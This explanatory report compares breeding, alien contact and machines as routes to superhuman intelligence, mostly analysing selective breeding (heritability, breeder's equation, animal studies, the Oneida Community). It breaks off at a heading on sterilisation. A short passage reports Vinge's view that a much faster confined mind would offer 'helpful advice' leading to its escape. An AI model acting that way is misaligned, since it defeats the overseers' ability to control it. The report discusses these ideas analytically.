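# Breeding, Alien Contact or Machines: Comparing the Routes to Superhuman Intelligence

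## What would count as superhuman intelligence, and how might it arise?

Superhuman intelligence is general mental ability beyond that of any human who has lived. People have imagined several ways of reaching it. A society could breed people for intelligence over many generations. Humans could come into contact with an older extraterrestrial civilisation whose members are already more intelligent than we are. Or engineers could build such a mind, most likely as artificial intelligence (AI). These routes belong to genetics, astronomy and computer science, which rarely share a vocabulary, and "superhuman" can mean a modest achievement in one field and an enormous one in another. Any comparison of the routes therefore has to begin by defining what counts as superhuman.

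### Two thresholds

Writers on this subject often use John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, to represent the top of the human range. A person somewhat abler than von Neumann would have superhuman intelligence but would not be a superintelligence, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used since the 1990s for something much stronger. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His later definition, which Wilks (2019) quotes in a critical lecture on AI risk, requires intellects that greatly outperform the best current minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks points out that the definition has to be broad because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic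 and chess.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes finer distinctions in *Superintelligent*. A "weakly superhuman" performer beats every human most of the time, while a "strongly superhuman" one beats them all by a significant margin. He requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in every domain, except where perfect play already exists, as in noughts and crosses, and nobody can do better than a draw.

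Breeding might well meet the lower standard but not the higher one. A participant in the online discussion of *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's work, imagined a person far above von Neumann on intelligence tests. Given time to study, this person could perhaps master any single field better than anyone else, but would struggle to master all of them at once because human time and memory are limited. The person would also take some twenty years to grow up and would think with ordinary neurons. Someone who argues that selection could produce people cleverer than any in history may therefore be right without having given any reason to expect a superintelligence. People also commonly make the reverse mistake of assuming that, because a bred genius would fall far short of an advanced machine, breeding cannot beat the human record.

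### What an IQ score can and cannot express

The IQ scale is poorly suited to marking either threshold, although discussions of genetic selection often use it for both. Psychologists give an IQ test to a sample of the population, rank the results, and convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a mean of 100. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean, is 15 points. About 68 per cent of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115, and about 95 per cent within two. Because a score shows only how a person ranks relative to others, someone with an IQ of 150 does not have one and a half times the intelligence of someone with 100.

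Written as a formula, IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve then gives the rarity of each score:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
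| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

In a world of about eight billion people, the highest IQ should be near 195. A score of 200 would need a population more than nine times as large, and no conceivable population would be large enough for a score of 300. Even scores above roughly 150 depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on any count of test-takers, since test makers usually set their norms on a few thousand people. Scores above 200 do circulate, and one participant in the *SRG 4* discussion repeats such a figure for Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. Older tests for children could produce numbers like that because they used "IQ" for a different quantity, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200.

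*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) includes a table of possible IQ gains from genetic selection, which puts the eventual limit at more than 100 points but fewer than 300. Such a figure is the sum, in IQ points, of the small effects that genetic variants have among people alive today. Nobody knows whether those effects would keep adding up so far outside the measured range, or what the resulting person could do.

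These calculations depend on heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Geneticists write it as a ratio of variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The version relevant to breeding is h² = V_A / V_P, where V_P is all the variation in the trait and V_A is the part due to genetic effects that parents pass on additively. This ratio is used in the breeder's equation to predict the gain per generation. Heritability describes differences among people, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that half of one person's intelligence comes from genes and half from upbringing. It also depends on the environment. If a country gave every child equally good food and schooling, differences in upbringing would shrink and heritability would rise, even if no one's genes changed.

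Better measurement can also change heritability estimates. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on genetics research from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common genetic variants explain over 33 per cent of the variance in existing test scores, and would explain over 44 per cent with better testing. Even when heritability is high, a change in environment can shift everyone's scores substantially. *SRG 4* puts the rise in average scores at about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

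### Speed, numbers and quality

A ranking of individual people also doesn't cover a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one, or a million minds working as a unit. Bostrom deals with these cases by distinguishing forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain did. Running at ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge classed a sped-up human-equivalent mind as only "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would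 ever arrive at a human insight.

Quality superintelligence, which addresses the dog problem, is a mind at least as fast as a human one whose thinking is vastly better in quality. The gap is at least as wide as that between people and chimpanzees or elephants. Bostrom notes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. If so, the human advantage must lie largely in how the brain is organised, and a better organisation might bring talents that no human has ever had. This form of superintelligence is the closest to what selection for intelligence is meant to increase, though selection works only with variation that people already carry.

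Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system. In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects; one cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he included groups, but he thought a 50 per cent rise in world population would not be enough to produce a superintelligence. A planet with a million times Earth's population would qualify, because even if a Newton or an Einstein appeared only once in ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive at once.

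Counting groups as well as individuals gives biology a second route to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom thinks that a large population of genetically enhanced people, with education and institutions to match, might qualify collectively even if no member did alone. But people disagree about how much adding researchers helps. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant used four lists of important advances to estimate that output per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. A graphene researcher replied that scientists make the easy discoveries first, and that each of their own experiments had been much harder than the last. The estimate was informal, and the lists can't show whether extra scientists add little or discoveries get harder. Either would mean that a large enhanced population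 achieves less than multiplying its members' talent by their number would suggest.

### Where the list of routes comes from

The oldest modern arguments concern machines alone. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces them to Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and to a 1959 paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's wartime code-breaking team. The most widely quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not to happen within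 the twentieth century. He didn't list other routes to superhuman intelligence, though he thought building the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain.

The argument does not apply only to machines. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion replaced "machine" with "person" in the passage, so that an ultraintelligent person could improve people, and so on upwards. Others thought this version worked about as well as the original but had the same gap, since surpassing one's makers does not guarantee the ability to make something better still. One of them remarked that an ultraintelligent wasp might outclass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer.

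Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, expanded the list to four routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the natural intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also suspected that amplifying human intelligence with computers would be easier than building pure AI, since human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His list gives biology one sentence, which doesn't mention breeding.

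Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) added genetic selection and genetic engineering by name, alongside drugs, schooling and better institutions. Chapter 2 of his 2014 book of the same title then set out what has become the standard list: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces (devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer), and networks and organisations.

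Bostrom gives selective breeding a single paragraph in that chapter. He grants that it could work in principle, without any technology, but dismisses it for two reasons. A large-scale programme would face major political and moral obstacles. It would also take many generations unless selection were extremely strong, and biotechnology would make it pointless long before it finished. The rest of his discussion of biology concerns faster methods.

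Vinge and Bostrom both argued that because there are several routes, another may be open if one is blocked. That argument assumes that the routes fail independently. Four independent routes, each with an even chance of failing, would all fail only one time in sixteen. But Vinge wrote that three of his four routes depend in large part on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress could delay all three. A sceptic in the *SRG 4* discussion made the same objection to Bostrom's five routes and added that organisations and enhanced humans have limits of their own, which would leave only the digital routes. Progress on one route can also speed up another. In The Conversation, Bostrom argued that enhanced humans would not keep up with machines but would hasten their arrival, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science.

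Aliens appear on none of these lists. A sufficiently able extraterrestrial would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which left open what a superintelligence is made of. Good, Vinge and Bostrom probably omitted aliens because they were listing things people might make. The three-way comparison of breeding, contact and technology is therefore not theirs, and it appears to have no established originator.

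### Four tests

This report compares breeding, alien contact and machines on four criteria: time, ceiling, ability to steer, and harm. Time is the wait until the mind exists and can do useful work, which for a human being includes childhood. The ceiling is the highest intelligence the route can produce, and in particular whether it stops at superhuman intelligence or reaches superintelligence. Ability to steer is how much control people have over what the mind is like and what it wants, and whether they can correct or halt the process when it goes wrong. Good touched on this in 1965 when he called his machine the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Harm includes loss of freedom, and many of those affected would never have agreed to take part, such as children bred for a purpose or bystanders to a failed experiment.

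The ceiling affects how much the ability to steer matters. Ordinary people could outnumber and restrain one person slightly cleverer than von Neumann, but Vinge thought that confining a much faster mind was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He expected the prisoner to come up with "helpful advice" within a few years of the prisoner's own time that would incidentally lead to escape.

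## How fast and how far could selective breeding raise human intelligence?

Bostrom dismissed selective breeding partly because it would take many generations. Farm breeders can estimate how many with the breeder's equation, which needs only how heritable the trait is and how far the chosen parents exceed the rest of the population.

### The breeder's equation

Two parents with IQs of 130 are each 30 points above the mean. Part of that advantage comes from genetic variants whose effects add up, and parents can pass those on. The rest comes from upbringing, luck on the day of the test, and combinations of variants that sexual reproduction breaks up. If heritability is 0.5, the part that parents can pass on averages 15 points. A child receives half of each parent's genes, so it inherits 7.5 points from each on average, and its expected IQ is 115.

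The same reasoning works in symbols. Let P be a person's distance from the population mean, and let A be the part of that distance due to additive genetic effects. Among all the people with a given P, the average A is h²P. A child's expected distance from the mean is the average of its parents' A values, which is h² times the average of their P values. Taking the average over every chosen couple turns the parents' side into S, their advantage over the whole population, and the children's side into R, the gain in one generation:

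R = h²S

Children vary a great deal around this expectation. Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues explain the theory in *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture*. Children's genetic values centre on their parents' average, and the random reshuffling of genes in each egg and sperm spreads them around it. With a heritability of 0.5, the children of couples with the same average IQ still have a standard deviation of about 14 points, against 15 in the whole population. The equation therefore predicts averages but is a poor guide to any one child. Breeders can also use this variation to select parents for the next round.

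### From a mean of 100 to a mean of 200

Suppose a society lets only the top 10 per cent of people on an IQ test become parents. On a bell curve the cut-off falls at about 119, and the people above it average 126, so S is about 26 points.

| | Heritability 0.5 | Heritability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation | 13 points | 8 points |
| Generations to raise the mean by 100 points | 8 | 13 |
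| Time at 28 years per generation | about 220 years | about 360 years |

At the end of this, an ordinary person would have a score that only one person in 76 billion would reach today. That would fulfil a prediction about genetic technologies, made in *Superintelligence* and summarised in *SRG 4*, of a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

The example assumes that heritability, the spread of scores, schooling and health all stay the same, so that a point means the same thing in every generation. It also assumes that a tenth of the people can produce all the children. Each couple would need to have twenty children to keep the population level. If each couple had only two, the population would shrink tenfold every generation, falling from eight billion to eighty after eight generations.

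Cattle breeders avoid this problem by using very few males. A human programme could get the same 26 points by choosing half of the women and 1 per cent of the men. The women would average 12 points above the mean and have four children each, while the men would average 40 points above it and father 200 each. Selection that strict would almost certainly require coercion.

### What would slow the programme down

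The first loss appears after a single generation. Chosen parents are genetically more alike than people in general, so their children vary less and the next round of selection achieves less. Under standard theory, with a starting heritability of 0.5, the gain falls from 13 points in the first generation to 11 in the second, then levels off a little above 10. Raising the mean by 100 points therefore takes ten generations, or 280 years, instead of the eight generations it would take without this loss. With a starting heritability of 0.3, it takes fifteen generations, or 420 years.

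Breeding would produce an individual who beats the human record much sooner than a population with a mean of 200. If the programme raised a million children in each generation, the highest scorer would be nearly 70 points above the average for that generation. Even with the shrinking spread, that child would pass 195, the likely maximum today, in the third generation if heritability is 0.5 and in the fourth if it is 0.3. Breeding could therefore reach superhuman intelligence, the lower of the two thresholds, in roughly a century, plus the twenty years the child would need to grow up.

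Small programmes would also suffer from inbreeding. A population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation, where N is the effective number of parents. If N is 50, the loss is 1 per cent a generation, and by the seventh generation the average child is more inbred than the child of first cousins. Inbred children more often inherit two copies of the same harmful variant, which damages health and tends to lower test scores. With thousands of parents the loss is negligible over ten generations, so inbreeding would be a much bigger problem for a sect or a small colony than for a state.

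Selective breeding raises intelligence less when the tests used to choose parents are noisy. A person who comes top of an unreliable test has usually been lucky as well as able, and children do not inherit the luck. For a given strictness of selection, the gain in real ability is proportional to the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, puts the correlation between repeated tests at 0.9 to 0.95, even a year apart. With tests that reliable, a programme would lose about 5 per cent of its gain or less. With a reliability of 0.6, typical of a test lasting a few minutes, it would lose more than a fifth.

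Breeders must also wait until the candidates are old enough to test. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) reports that twin studies put the heritability of cognitive ability at about 0.2 in infancy and 0.6 in adulthood. Choosing parents by their scores as infants would therefore lose much of the benefit of selection, but tests at 16 would work well. Using DNA from 6,495 British children, Malawsky and colleagues estimated heritability at 0.46 at age 4 and 0.56 at 16, a difference that could be due to chance. They found no sign that different genes mattered at different ages. Since testing can finish before people usually have children, it wouldn't lengthen a 28-year generation. A programme in which people had children at 20 could complete ten generations in 200 years. The delay in detecting harm is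 more serious. If the selected variants caused an illness that begins at 50, nobody would see it until the next generation had grown up and perhaps had children.

### How heritable is intelligence?

All these timetables depend on h², and geneticists have argued about its value for decades. The oldest method of estimating it compares twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the heritability. Hsu reproduces results from six samples in the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. In the British sample, identical twins' general ability correlated at 0.67 and fraternal twins' at 0.43, which gives a heritability of 0.48. The six estimates range from 0.42 in Ohio to 0.70 in Australia.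 *Brain asymmetry and its association with inattention and heritability during neurodevelopment* reports a figure within that range for a recent American sample, 52 per cent for overall cognitive performance. Heritability in that sample was 61 per cent for crystallised ability (using learned knowledge) and 34 per cent for fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems).

Twin studies will overestimate heritability if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. They will also overestimate how much heritability a breeder can use if intelligence depends on particular combinations of genes, because identical twins share every combination but parents cannot pass those combinations on intact.

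Geneticists can now estimate heritability without twins by testing whether, among people who are not close relatives, those with slightly more similar DNA are also more similar in the trait. The largest such study, *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a British medical research database, and included rare variants that earlier studies had missed. The DNA differences it measured accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in scores on a short test of fluid intelligence. Comparisons among 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database gave an estimate of 41 per cent.

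These results are still disputed. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, argues that twin studies inflate heritability about twofold. He points out that the Biobank estimates for education and fluid intelligence started at 48 to 61 per cent and fell to between 32 and 34 per cent as Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for ancestry and then, in increasing detail, for birthplace. The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height. Children born in different parts of Britain differ slightly in their DNA and also in their schools and family incomes, so without these corrections, some effects of place are counted as effects of genes. Nobody knows whether the final correction was too weak or too strong.

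The blogger Scott Alexander gives the other camp's reply in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. The Biobank test is very short, with a reliability of only about 0.61, and random error makes any trait look less heritable than it is. Correcting for this error raises the genome-based estimate to about 55 per cent. The correction is sound, and it matters here because a breeding programme would use better tests. But measurement error cannot explain why the estimates for blood counts and other precisely measured traits also fall well below their twin estimates, so Alexander thinks neither side has won.

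Comparing full siblings should give a decisive estimate of heritability. Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* that chance determines which of a parent's genes a child gets, so genetic differences between full siblings are unrelated to neighbourhood, ancestry or the parents' choice of each other. According to Gusev, two large studies of this kind, one in Iceland and one with the genetic testing company 23andMe, both give an average heritability of about 30 per cent across the traits they covered. Neither settles the figure for intelligence. Alexander knows of only one such study of IQ, which estimated 75 per cent with a wide margin of error. For years of education, data from about 80,000 sibling pairs gave an estimate of 7.6 per cent, with a standard error larger than the estimate.

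Estimates of heritability depend heavily on which relatives are compared. *Beyond additive genetic effects* (Eftedal, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the national test results of 936,708 Norwegian pupils, scores that correlate strongly with IQ. It fitted a model in which relatives are alike only because of additive genes and the tendency of similar people to have children together. For blood relatives the model fitted almost perfectly, with a heritability of 0.80. But it predicted only about a third of the observed resemblance between "co-cousins", children who have a cousin in common but are not themselves related by blood. Including step-siblings and co-cousins lowered the heritability to 0.50, and the model then predicted a correlation of 0.50 between identical twins, when the real one was 0.86. Siblings by international adoption, whose resemblance such a model cannot explain,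 correlated at 0.15. Additive genes alone therefore cannot account for the whole pattern. Shared environments must contribute, and combinations of genes may too.

| Method | Estimate for cognitive ability | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Twins, six samples in Hsu | 0.42 to 0.70 | Similar treatment of identical twins; gene combinations |
| Norwegian relatives, Eftedal and colleagues | 0.50 or 0.80 | Changes with the relatives included |
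| British relatives, Wainschtein and colleagues | 0.41 | Short test; relatives share environments |
| Genomes of unrelated people, Wainschtein and colleagues | 0.33, or about 0.55 corrected for test error | Geography |
| Differences between siblings, one study cited by Alexander | 0.75 | Very wide margin of error |

If able parents raise their children's scores mainly through upbringing, part of the resemblance between parents and children is not genetic, and selective breeding cannot build it up over generations. Dolan (2025), in *Genetics, not shared environments, drives parent-child similarities in cognitive ability*, reports that the psychologist Tobias Wolfram and his colleagues looked for this effect in German families with twins and found little sign of it, even in children aged five and six. Their model assumes that people choose partners directly for their ability, and Wolfram acknowledges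 that real courtship may work differently.

The heritability range of 0.3 to 0.5 used in the worked example covers most of the plausible values. A figure at the hereditarian end would shorten the timetable only modestly, while a very low one would lengthen it more. Alexander mentions that removing the remaining confounders might leave 10 to 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, a programme would gain about 4 points a generation and need about 26 generations, or more than 700 years, to raise the mean by 100. It would still work, because selection can raise the mean at any heritability above zero.

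### What selection has done to animals

Nobody has run a breeding experiment on human intelligence, but breeders have selected animals for learning ability and for brain size. In the best-known case, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats at Berkeley between the 1920s and the 1940s. He counted the errors that a genetically mixed group made in a maze, mated the best performers with one another and the worst with one another, and repeated this in each later generation. After seven generations, the scores of his "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines barely overlapped, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*. Two bell curves of equal width overlap so little only when their means are about four standard deviations apart, which would be 60 points on the IQ scale.

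Tryon's expectations are a poor explanation for the differences between his lines, though sceptics have wondered whether they influenced the results. In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that ordinary rats were bright or dull, and the students recorded small differences in the expected direction. The differences between Tryon's lines were far larger, and he used automated equipment so that nobody handled the rats during a test. Maternal care is also an unlikely cause, because he had mothers of each line rear pups from the other.

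Later work found that the bright line was better at running mazes but not more intelligent in general. In *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, Markowitz and Becker (1969) tested the ability of 100 descendants of the two lines to tell visual signals apart. The "dull" rats consistently did better, and they called the traditional labels "clearly faulty". Tryon had selected for whatever reduced errors in one apparatus, which might include motivation or the use of particular senses.

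Human intelligence tests cover more abilities than a maze does. People who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on number puzzles and spatial problems, and Hsu defines general ability as the single score that best summarises these correlations. Selecting on a wide range of tests would therefore make a result as narrow as Tryon's less likely. The same problem might still appear to a lesser degree, with later generations improving more on the tests than at the things the tests are supposed to predict. Breeders would have to check each generation's achievements outside testing, which would add decades.

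An advantage of this kind can also depend on how the animals grow up. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, reared rats from other strains that had been bred over generations to be bright or dull. The dull rats caught up with the bright ones in cages with plenty of objects to explore, and the bright rats fell to the level of the dull ones in restricted cages. A human population bred for intelligence could likewise lose much of its advantage in a famine or a collapse of schooling, and improving the conditions in which ordinary children grow up may achieve some of the same gains more cheaply.

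Selecting for larger brains has had drawbacks in fish. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After only two generations, the large-brained lines had brains about 9 per cent bigger than the small-brained lines, and their females did better in a test of numerical learning. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, and their first broods were about a fifth smaller. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and the fish apparently put less into digestion and reproduction. Well-fed humans might escape some of these drawbacks, but lower fertility would be a problem for a programme that depended on a few parents having large families.

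None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether selection soon uses up the variation it depends on. The best evidence comes from maize. Near the end of the nineteenth century, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein content of its kernels, and their successors have continued for more than 100 generations. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who reported that the difference in oil content between the high and low lines had reached about 32 times the original standard deviation. The high-oil line was still improving, with no apparent decline in the variation available to select. For comparison, a rise of 100 IQ points is 6.7 standard deviations. Breeding has also increased egg laying in chickens, from about one egg a month in their wild ancestors to nearly one a day in farm hens.

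Maize oil content is a much simpler trait than intelligence, and half of the experiment selected for less oil. The experiment also ran for 100 generations, which would take 2,800 years in humans. Still, it shows that selection can go beyond the best individual in the starting population. Similarly, an ordinary modern hen probably lays more eggs than any wild hen ever did.

### How much room do existing genes leave?

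Hsu uses the same observation to argue that humans could far exceed von Neumann without any new mutations. Suppose that N genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a similar small amount, and that each has one form that raises it and one that lowers it. The number of favourable forms a person carries behaves like the number of heads in N coin tosses. Most people fall close to the average, because a long series of tosses rarely produces a large excess of heads. One standard deviation is an excess of roughly √N favourable forms.

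Hsu puts N at about 10,000, so √N is 100. He guesses that von Neumann stood six standard deviations above the mean, which would take about 600 more favourable forms than average and leave thousands still to gain. A person who had essentially all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above the mean. No such person has ever lived because the chance of so many tosses landing heads is far too small for the number of humans ever born, but selection raises that chance in every generation.

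The figure of 100 is too high even on Hsu's account, because it ignores how common the variants are. In his more detailed illustration, the unfavourable forms are rare, with a frequency of 10 per cent. An average person carries 1,000 of them, and a person three standard deviations above average carries 900. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 gives a gain of 30 standard deviations. These standard deviations cover only the genetic part of the variation in IQ, so each is worth 10.6 points at a heritability of 0.5. This lowers the ceiling to about 320 points above the mean.

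His evidence for 10,000 variants is also weak. He looked for a signal of about 40 variants against statistical noise of 50 to 100, using data from a few thousand people. But even if N were only 1,000, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 110 points above the mean, still higher than the best score expected among everyone now alive. The claim that existing variants could produce a person with superhuman intelligence is therefore much more secure than any particular estimate of the maximum.

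Interactions between genes are the most serious difficulty. A variant's effect may depend on which other variants a person carries, in which case adding up separate effects gives the wrong total. Hsu answers that most of the variation between people is additive, whatever the underlying biology. If two unfavourable variants are each rare, few people have both, so their interaction contributes little to the differences in a population. Additive models also predict milk yield well in dairy cattle.

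That defence covers comparisons between living people, nearly all of whom carry between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants in Hsu's illustration. It is weaker for someone who carries none, because researchers measure each variant's effect in people who have about 1,000 others. If a harmful variant does less damage in a genome with few other faults, each removal brings a smaller benefit than the last. A rise of 100 points would be a less drastic extrapolation, since it requires removing only about 300 of the 1,000.

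The size of gene interactions for intelligence is unclear. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares height with body mass index, which is weight adjusted for height. For height, whole-genome data recover about 0.7 of the 0.8 heritability found in twin studies. For body mass index they recover only 0.3 of 0.7, which suggests that combinations of genes may matter a good deal. Gusev thinks interactions play a limited role in most traits but agrees that body mass index may be an exception. The gap between twin and genomic estimates for intelligence could have the same cause, or it could come from shared environments and poor tests. The maize lines support Hsu's view, since they kept responding to selection far outside their original range.

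The evidence that higher scores bring greater achievement also stops far below an IQ of 200, at the level reached by about one person in 10,000. In a long-running American study of mathematically and verbally gifted children, those who scored at that level at age 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just entered the top 1 per cent. Above that level there are too few people to study. Breeders could still rank candidates with harder tests, but they would have no independent way of knowing whether a 13-point gain at the top of the scale was worth as much as one near the middle.

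### Limits of the body

Anatomy limits gains in intelligence less than the tight fit of newborns' heads through the pelvis might suggest, because brain volume correlates with test scores at only about 0.2 to 0.3. If the genetic correlation is similar, raising the average IQ by 100 points would enlarge the average brain by about 1.3 to 2 standard deviations, or 12 to 18 per cent. Many people today have brains that big. The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so the extra tissue would raise resting energy use by 2 to 4 per cent, which is trivial for anyone with enough to eat. Surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal.

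Anatomy matters much more for the higher threshold, superintelligence. A brain ten times the present size would need twice as much energy as the whole resting body now uses, and it would be too heavy for a human neck. Selection also cannot make nerve signals as fast as electronic ones. It redistributes variants that people already have. Hsu notes that two humans differ at about one position in 1,000 in their DNA, while humans and chimpanzees differ at about one in 100. Most of the genetic changes that separate the two species are therefore identical in all humans, so breeding has no variation in them to select. Hsu describes people as differing mainly in how the brain's parts are combined, and hardly at all in what the parts are. Breeding could plausibly produce a population of people abler than von Neumann, but it offers no obvious way to produce a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond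 a chimpanzee's.

Going further would require new mutations and time for selection to spread them, which is how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection is far slower than a breeding programme because it depends on abler people happening to have more children. If parents in each generation averaged a tenth of an IQ point above the population mean and heritability were 0.5, average IQ would rise by 100 points in 2,000 generations, or 56,000 years. This assumes that abler people consistently have more children, but there is little heritable variation in family size for selection to act on. Wainschtein and colleagues could attribute only 7.5 per cent of the differences in people's number of children to their genomes. Our ancestors' brains took about three million years, or more than 100,000 generations, to roughly triple in volume.

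## What would a human breeding programme do to the people in it?

A breeding programme can raise the next generation's intelligence only by changing who has children, and it works faster the more people it keeps from becoming parents. The table compares four rules, assuming a heritability of 0.5 and ignoring the loss from chosen parents being genetically alike.

| Rule in every generation | Who has no genetic children | Gain per generation | Time to raise the mean by 100 points |
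|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top 10 per cent become parents | 90 per cent of people | 13 points | about 220 years |
| All women have children, but only by the top 1 per cent of men | 99 per cent of men | 10 points | about 280 years |
| The bottom 10 per cent have no children | 10 per cent of people | 1.5 points | about 1,900 years |
| The top 10 per cent have three children each and everyone else has two | Nobody | 0.6 points | about 4,500 years |

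A government probably couldn't achieve the last rule with bonuses and persuasion, because the ablest tenth of the population would need to have 50% more children than everyone else. Even under that rule, a programme would have had to start in about 2400 BC to finish today.

Sperm donation offers a partial way round this trade-off. A woman of average ability who chose a donor from the top 1 per cent would have children with an expected IQ of 110, without any prohibitions. But for a whole community to gain 10 points every generation, nearly all the men in each generation would have to agree to raise other men's children. If nine families in ten kept to the plan in each generation, only about a third would remain after ten generations. The founders can't consent for their descendants, so the programme would either shrink as descendants left or become compulsory.

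### Planned births at Oneida

The Oneida Community, a Christian commune of about 300 people in New York State, came closer than anyone else to breeding people for ability. Its members shared their property and regarded every man as married to every woman. Their leader, John Humphrey Noyes, had read Charles Darwin and Francis Galton, the English scientist who later coined the word "eugenics". *Stirpiculture* (Prince, 2017) describes how 38 men and 53 women signed pledges in 1869 to have children as Noyes directed. The women declared that they had "no rights or personal feelings in regard to child-bearing" that might obstruct his choices, and promised to become "martyrs to science" if necessary.

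Over the next ten years the community had 58 live births under the scheme. Noyes and his inner circle decided who could become parents, except for about fifteen months when a committee of six men and six women did so. Spiritual maturity was the main criterion until Noyes's son Theodore, a doctor, steered the committee towards physical health. Noyes fathered nine of the children, more than any other man.

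Hilda Herrick Noyes and George Wallingford Noyes, who both grew up in the community, reported in *The Oneida Community Experiment in Stirpiculture* (1923) that the committee refused 9 of 51 applications. If it had ranked the applicants perfectly by IQ and refused the lowest, the remaining parents would have averaged less than 5 points above the whole group, and their children would have gained about 2 points. Chance alone moves the average of 58 children by about that much, so nobody could have detected the gain. Intelligence tests also did not exist until 1905, about 25 years after the last of these births.

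Noyes and Noyes could count deaths. By 1921 only 6 of the 58 children had died, when American death rates for 1870 would have predicted 45. That comparison overstates the experiment's success, because death rates fell steeply during the children's lives. New York's rates for 1910 would have predicted 27. That is still far more than 6, but the children also had good food, quarantine and excellent nursing. Theodore Noyes gave most of the credit to sanitation, along with a little common sense about who had children with whom.

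The scheme separated children from their parents. Babies stayed with their mothers for about nine months, then spent their days in a communal Children's House, and from eighteen months lived there entirely. The community kept parents' visits short because it considered strong attachment selfish. Prince also describes Mary Jones and Victor Hawley, who wanted a child together. The committee refused because it found Jones too sickly and too inclined to motherly love, and the community ordered the couple to separate for two months. Jones later had a stillborn child by another man, and in 1877 she and Hawley left the community.

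Resentment over such refusals and the bonds that formed between approved couples helped to break up the community. It gave up group marriage in August 1879, and the breeding scheme ended after one generation. Of the 55 children who reached marriageable age, 18 married one another and 32 married outsiders. The company that took over the community's businesses later burned a truckload of community records, so historians know little about how the participants felt.

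### Compulsory sterilisation in the United States

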